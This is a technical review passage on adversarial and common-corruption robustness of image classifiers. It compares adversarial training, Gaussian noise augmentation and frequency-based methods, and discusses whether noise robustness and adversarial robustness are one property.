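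This network also had little adversarial robustness to preserve, because it had trained only on one-step attacks. Chan and colleagues' PGD-trained network, which trained against stronger attacks, scored only 56.4% on fog and 41.2% on contrast. Their comparison doesn't include a version of that network with the push towards high frequencies. They also report that the push makes networks less robust to attacks, so it may undo some of the protection gained from adversarial training.

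Another option is to learn which frequencies the network should use. *Robust Learning with Frequency Domain Regularization* (Guo and Ouyang, 2020) gives each convolutional layer a mask that switches individual frequencies on or off, and trains the masks along with the weights. The first layer learned to block 69% of its frequencies and the last less than 2%. With a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the masks raised accuracy from 85.1% to 86.8% on fog, from 70.9% to 73.4% on contrast and from 50.4% to 57.3% on impulse noise. Clean accuracy also rose slightly. These gains are over a standard network, which doesn't have the weakness at low frequencies that adversarial training causes. They therefore don't show that the masks remedy that weakness, although Guo and Ouyang present them as a remedy.

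Some penalties produce a similar trade-off without any attacks. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (Saikia, Schmid and Brox, 2021) penalises differences between neighbouring values in the first layer's output, which trains the network to smooth out fine detail. On ImageNet-100 with AugMix, the average error on corrupted images fell from 40.9% to 35.9%, but errors rose on fog, contrast and brightness, and clean error rose from 11.8% to 14.8%. Pushing a network towards low frequencies doesn't always do as much harm. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) trains networks with a penalty based on how similar pairs of images are, pixel by pixel, and reports that these networks rely more on low frequencies and are more robust to corruptions, especially high-frequency ones.

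Saikia and colleagues average the predictions of two networks, one trained with noise, blur and the smoothing penalty, and the other with changes in contrast. This improves accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images without lowering it on clean ones, and takes the same computation as any other pair of networks. But the second network trains on one of the test corruptions, so its results on contrast are weak evidence of how it handles corruptions it hasn't trained on.

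Averaging an adversarially trained network's predictions with a standard one's would probably weaken the defence, because the standard network can determine the result whenever it is more confident. Suppose an attack makes the standard network 99% confident that a frog is a truck, while the adversarially trained one still gives "frog" 80%. The average gives "truck" at least 49.5% and "frog" at most 40.5%, so the attack succeeds.

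### Methods that aim at both kinds of robustness

Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, imitate how human vision loses detail away from the point of focus. Their method, R-Blur, adds Gaussian noise to each picture, then blurs it and removes colour, doing both more strongly farther from a chosen point. At test time, the method uses five such points. Shah and Raj tested R-Blur with 25 steps of APGD and took precautions against attacks failing for technical reasons.

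R-Blur resisted attacks much better than an ordinary ResNet but less well than adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.008, about 2/255. On common corruptions, it beat adversarial training by up to 7 points on average. That advantage could come largely from the benchmark's noise and blur corruptions, because R-Blur also applies noise and blur in training. Both kinds of training tend to make networks rely on low frequencies, so R-Blur may not do well on fog despite its good average.

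In theory, augmentation alone could help with both attacks and corruptions. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, assume that an augmentation can produce every picture within some small distance of the original. They show that keeping the loss low on those pictures also keeps it low when the network's weights change slightly, and use this to derive a tighter bound on the error under other kinds of change to the pictures. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, they found that AugMix produces many pictures close to the original, while DeepAugment, which distorts pictures with a second network, produces almost none.

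This assumption is hard to meet. Yoo and Yoon check it by measuring how far augmented pictures lie from the originals, but distance doesn't show whether the augmented pictures cover every direction. AugMix combines a limited set of transformations, so it could produce many nearby pictures and still miss most of the directions an attacker could use. Their argument is a reason to test augmented networks against attacks, but it doesn't show that AugMix can replace adversarial training.

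*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* presents a newer form of adversarial training that beats the ordinary form by an average of 0.57 points across 19 corruptions. This average doesn't rule out a large loss on fog, since it would be about the same if accuracy fell by 10 points on fog and rose by 1.2 points on each of the other 18 corruptions.

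## Are noise robustness and adversarial robustness one property?

The two are closely linked, but they are not one property. Ford and colleagues describe errors in random noise and adversarial errors as "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". That could mean any of three things:

- A network that makes errors in random noise must also have errors very close to its images.
- Training for one kind of robustness improves the other.
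- The two kinds of robustness are the same property, so a network can't have one without the other.

There is strong evidence that networks that make errors on noisy images also tend to make errors on images very close to the original. Adversarial training usually improves robustness to noise too, but training on noise gives much less protection against adversarial attacks. Some networks have one kind of robustness and lack the other, so the two can't be the same property. Neither kind of robustness protects a network against fog corruption.

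### From errors in noise to nearby errors

The argument of Ford and colleagues starts with a classifier whose boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, like a plane cutting through the space of images. Suppose an image lies at distance d from this boundary. Gaussian noise moves the image in thousands of directions at once, but only movement straight towards the boundary can cause an error. Along any single direction, the noise is just a normal random number with standard deviation σ. So if the network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, then

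$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal probability function Φ used earlier. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ is about −2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 implies an error at distance 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away from the original. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer than the noisy copies that revealed it.

The ratio is large because each image has 3,072 pixel values. In three dimensions, the same noise would typically move a point by only 0.17, which is less than the distance to the error. In 3,072 dimensions, almost all of the noise's length lies in directions that don't affect the label, while an attacker can put the whole perturbation into the one direction that does. So adversarial perturbations can be tiny even if the boundary doesn't have a strange shape.

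Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images fell close to the line for a flat boundary. This held for standard and noise-trained networks, and roughly for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which departed from the line the most.

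In one of their ImageNet examples, a picture of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula for a flat boundary puts the nearest "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, where the network labelled the image "indri", a kind of lemur. If that boundary were also flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would be labelled "indri". Ford and colleagues don't report the actual share, so the example confirms the formula only for the "poodle" label.

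### A bound that holds for every classifier

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality removes the need to assume a flat boundary. For any classifier that misclassifies a share μ < 1/2 of an image's noisy copies, at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given error rate, no boundary shape keeps errors farther away than a flat one.

Robustness to attacks therefore requires a very low error rate in noise. For half of an image's noisy copies at σ = 0.1 to be more than 0.5 (the usual ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10) from any error, the error rate in that noise must be below about 3 in 10 million. Ford and colleagues trained and tested a network at this noise level, and for about 40% of test images, it misclassified at least 1 in 1,000 noisy copies. By the theorem, at least half of the noisy copies of each of those images lie within 0.31 of an error.

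Ford and colleagues compared five networks with the bound and found that all five were close to it. They conclude that adversarial training increases the distance to the nearest error mainly by lowering the error rate in noise. But PGD can miss the nearest error and so overestimate that distance, which would make a network look closer to the bound than it is.

The theorem concerns the distance from a *noisy* image to the nearest error, whereas adversarial robustness usually means the distance from a clean one. A classifier could be right about every image within distance 1 of a clean image and wrong about every image beyond that. It would misclassify practically every noisy copy at σ = 0.1, because these lie about 5.5 away, yet no attack shorter than 1 would succeed on the clean image. For clean images, the evidence for the link between noise robustness and adversarial robustness therefore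 comes from the experiments with real networks, not from the theorem.

The bound also works in only one direction. A high error rate in noise means that there must be errors close to the image, but errors can also be close when the rate is low, because random noise can miss a thin region of errors next to the image.

### Does training for one improve the other?

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation each improved both kinds of robustness. Both methods increased the average distance to the nearest error and the amount of noise a network could take before it misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of an image. Ford and colleagues describe the effect of Gaussian augmentation on adversarial robustness as moderate.

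Ford and colleagues also used this link to check published defences against adversarial attacks. Several defences for ImageNet, including JPEG compression and random resizing, had seemed to stop attacks but only disrupted the gradients that the attacks follow. None of the ones the group tested improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a quick test in noise would have raised doubts about them before anyone designed a stronger attack.

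Both methods also lower accuracy on fog and low contrast, and both make a CIFAR-10 network rely more on low frequencies. These similar side effects suggest that the methods change related things about the network. Kireev and colleagues point out that when the noise and the perturbation radius are small enough, both methods amount to penalising the gradient of the loss. That can't be the whole mechanism, because penalising the gradient directly gave a smaller average gain on corrupted images than either method. The shared drops in accuracy are evidence about what the training methods do, which is a separate question from whether the two kinds of robustness are the same.

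In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained 18-layer ResNets to sort ImageNet pictures into five groups (birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish) and tested them on ten common perturbations. Their robustness score is accuracy on the perturbed pictures divided by accuracy on clean ones, so a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy. The table compares their standard network with one trained on PGD attacks.

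| Perturbation | Standard | Adversarially trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 | +0.16 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 | +0.14 |
| Interference patterns | 0.81 | 0.88 | +0.07 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.79 | +0.01 |
| Obstruction | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| Colour change | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 | −0.03 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 | −0.07 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 | −0.08 |
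| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

In the table, adversarial training makes models much more robust to noise and blur but much less robust to contrast changes, and these effects cancel in the average. Laugros and colleagues conclude from the unchanged average that the two kinds of robustness are independent, meaning that adversarial training neither helps nor hurts with common perturbations overall. But the large changes for individual perturbations don't look like independence.

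Whether they cancel depends on which perturbations are included. Laugros and colleagues kept one kind of noise and one kind of blur, because networks trained on one kind also did well on the others. This is a sensible way to avoid counting the same ability several times, but it gives noise and blur little weight. Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark has three kinds of noise and four of blur. If the extra kinds had the same scores as those in the table, weighting noise and blur by these counts would give averages of 0.88 for the adversarially trained network and 0.83 for the standard one, and the apparent independence would disappear.

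Their evidence in the other direction is stronger. They trained another network on all ten perturbations, which raised its average score from 0.85 to 0.97 and its score on Gaussian noise to 0.96. But under a PGD attack it scored only 0.01, compared with 0.00 for the standard network and 0.42 for the adversarially trained one. So a network can become very robust to noise and many other perturbations while gaining almost no robustness to adversarial attacks.

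This doesn't contradict the moderate benefit that Ford and colleagues found from noise training. Laugros and colleagues drew each attack's strength at random, averaging about 7/255 on the usual scale. At that strength, both networks without adversarial training score close to zero, so a small gain might show up only against weaker attacks. Noise was also only one of ten training perturbations, so the network may have seen less of it.

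*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison, supports the same asymmetry. It used 229 models, covering seven datasets and ten architectures, to compare adversarial training with methods designed to resist random perturbations, including training on Gaussian noise. Adversarial training improved robustness to both attacks and random perturbations, and in most cases it beat the specialised methods even against random perturbations. The specialised methods kept more clean accuracy and had a smaller gap between training and test performance, but gave less protection against attacks.

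*PRBench* measures robustness to random changes inside a small ball around each image. A model that fully resists attacks within that ball also fully resists random changes within it, because the ball contains no errors. The reverse doesn't hold, since an attack can find a region of errors so thin that random changes almost never land in it. The benchmark's random changes are a much easier case than fog, or even the noise in CIFAR-10-C, because both lie far outside the usual balls.

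### One kind of robustness without the other

Ford and colleagues found evidence that noise robustness and adversarial robustness are not one property, because different training methods improved each one most. Gaussian augmentation did more to increase the noise a network could tolerate, while adversarial training did more to increase the distance to the nearest error. If the decision boundary were flat, that distance would be 2.33 times the noise level that causes a 1% error rate. The adversarially trained network's errors tended to be farther away than this, so its performance in noise underestimates its resistance to attacks.

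The adversarially trained MNIST network mentioned earlier is a clearer counterexample. It resists small ℓ∞ perturbations of handwritten digits but is less accurate than a standard network under several kinds of noise. The table gives Ford and colleagues' accuracies in per cent.

| Test images | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9 | 78.2 |
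| Pepper noise (scattered extreme pixels) | 81.4 | 27.5 |
| Noise limited to the 100 main directions of variation | 63.3 | 47.1 |
| Random warping | 89.5 | 93.2 |

The 18.7-point loss in Gaussian noise is far larger than the 0.8-point loss on clean digits. Ford and colleagues attribute the loss in noise to a shortcut that MNIST allows. Nearly every pixel in its images is close to black (0) or white (1), so a network can learn to round each pixel to the nearer of the two. Rounding removes every change smaller than about half the brightness range, which defeats an attacker who may change each pixel only a little.

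Gaussian noise has no such limit on each pixel. At σ = 0.3, it would push about 5% of pixels, or some 37 of the 784 in a digit, across a half-way threshold, and rounding would turn each of these into a full-strength error. Pepper noise already consists of full-strength errors, so rounding does not remove it. This explains why the protection fails, but not fully why the network does *worse* than the standard one.

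Photographs have many intermediate shades, so the same shortcut is much less available on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and Ford and colleagues treat MNIST as a special case. The MNIST result is still enough to show that noise robustness and adversarial robustness are not the same property. It also shows a weakness in using noise to check defences, since the check would have cast doubt on a network that does resist the attacks it was trained for.

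Noise training has its own failure, which Kireev and colleagues call σ-overfitting. Their CIFAR-10 network trained with σ = 0.05 on every image does best near that level, and its loss rises when there is less noise, so robustness to one level of noise doesn't guarantee robustness to a weaker level of the same noise.

This happens because nearly all noisy images at σ = 0.05 lie in a thin shell about 2.77 away from the original. Noise training lowers the average loss on that shell without controlling the loss inside it. Adversarial training covers the inside of a much smaller ball around the original image. The adversarially trained network that Kireev and colleagues tested, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, did not show this pattern.

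Mixing in clean images reduces σ-overfitting but may not eliminate it. Kireev and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet-100 with noise on half the images, and its loss at σ = 0.2 was still about 1.6 times its loss at σ = 0.45. Ford and colleagues varied the noise level during training, so their networks should be less affected than those trained at a single level.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

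Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, offer a more mathematical way to connect the two methods. They derive a lower bound on the probability that a classifier is right under random noise. They write it in terms of the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, but several terms cancel and leave a simple inequality:

$$P(\text{error in noise})\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[L(x+\delta)\right]}{L_{\min}}$$

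The numerator is the average loss over noisy copies of the image, and L_min is the lowest loss a misclassified input can have. With the usual cross-entropy loss, L_min is at least 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), because a network that misclassifies an input assigns the right class a probability of at most one half. An average loss of 0.069 over the noisy copies would therefore guarantee an error rate of at most 10% on them.

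Lowering this average is just what Gaussian augmentation tries to do. The new method pursues the same goal with adversarial examples. It samples perturbations that tend to have a high loss, then gives each sample a weight proportional to

$$e^{-cL}$$

where c is the same constant that controls how strongly the sampling favours a high loss. In theory, the weights exactly undo the bias in the sampling and recover the average over ordinary noise. Without them, the worst examples dominate, as they do in standard adversarial training.

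Training for average-case robustness and training for worst-case robustness can use the same examples and differ only in how much weight they give the worst ones. Zhang and colleagues report that their method consistently improves robustness to random perturbations, and that adding the weights to PGD training can improve this robustness too. If average-case and worst-case robustness were the same property, giving the worst cases less weight shouldn't help.

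*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats noise robustness and adversarial robustness as two ends of a spectrum. An intermediate requirement is that the network be right about most, but not necessarily all, perturbations in a ball. This is easier to meet than full adversarial robustness and reduces accuracy less. A spectrum seems a better description than either "one property" or "independent", at least for small perturbations.

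### Why neither kind covers fog

Ford and colleagues themselves reported the losses on fog and contrast, wrote that the relationship is "more complicated" for corruptions other than noise, and tied adversarial robustness only to "certain kinds of distributional shift". Their results support this narrower claim, but not the broader suggestion in their abstract that adversarial robustness should improve along with performance on more general and realistic corruptions.

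Gaussian noise has very little energy at the low frequencies where fog mostly alters an image. It spreads its energy evenly across the 1,024 frequencies in each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, so the nine lowest get under 1%. At σ = 0.1, the strongest noise used in training, the noise has a total length (L2 norm) of 5.54, but typically only about 0.5 in those nine frequencies. Yin and colleagues tested networks on noise confined to the same nine frequencies with a length of 8, about fifteen times as much. Fog at severity 5 changes an image by a length of 10.2 on average.

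The gap is even larger for adversarial training. In the ℓ2 experiments of Kireev and colleagues, a training radius of 0.1 worked best for corruptions. The mildest fog moves an image 28 times that distance, and severe fog moves it about a hundred times that distance.

Adversarial training helps a great deal with severe Gaussian noise, even though this noise moves an image more than fifty times the training radius, so distance alone can't be the reason. The flat boundary suggests that what matters is how far the noise moves an image toward it. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves an image by 5.54 in total but by only about 0.1 in any one direction, including toward the boundary, and this is about the same as the training radius. Pushing the boundary back a little in every direction can therefore prevent many errors on noisy images.

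Fog changes broad areas of the picture together, so it concentrates its change to the image in far fewer directions than noise does. If one of those directions points even partly towards the decision boundary, fog can move the image several units that way, and moving the boundary back by 0.1 units makes little difference.

Training at a radius of 10 could not solve the problem either. The average CIFAR-10 image is only 11.2 away from a flat grey one, so an attacker allowed a change of size 10 could erase almost the whole picture, and no classifier can be right about every image within that radius.

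Performance on fog thus depends on how a network behaves far outside its training radius, which adversarial training doesn't directly control. Adversarial training can help or hurt there, as the gain on frost and the loss on fog show. Protection against attacks, by contrast, mostly ends near the training radius, as Kireev and colleagues note. A network may therefore handle random noise well at a distance where an attacker would easily defeat it.

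At these distances, an attacker may not need to study the network. Yin and colleagues found that adding certain single-frequency waves with an ℓ2 norm of 24 to ImageNet images brought accuracy below 10%, though people could still recognise what the images showed. Like an ordinary corruption, the same wave works on many images without gradients or a separate search for each one.
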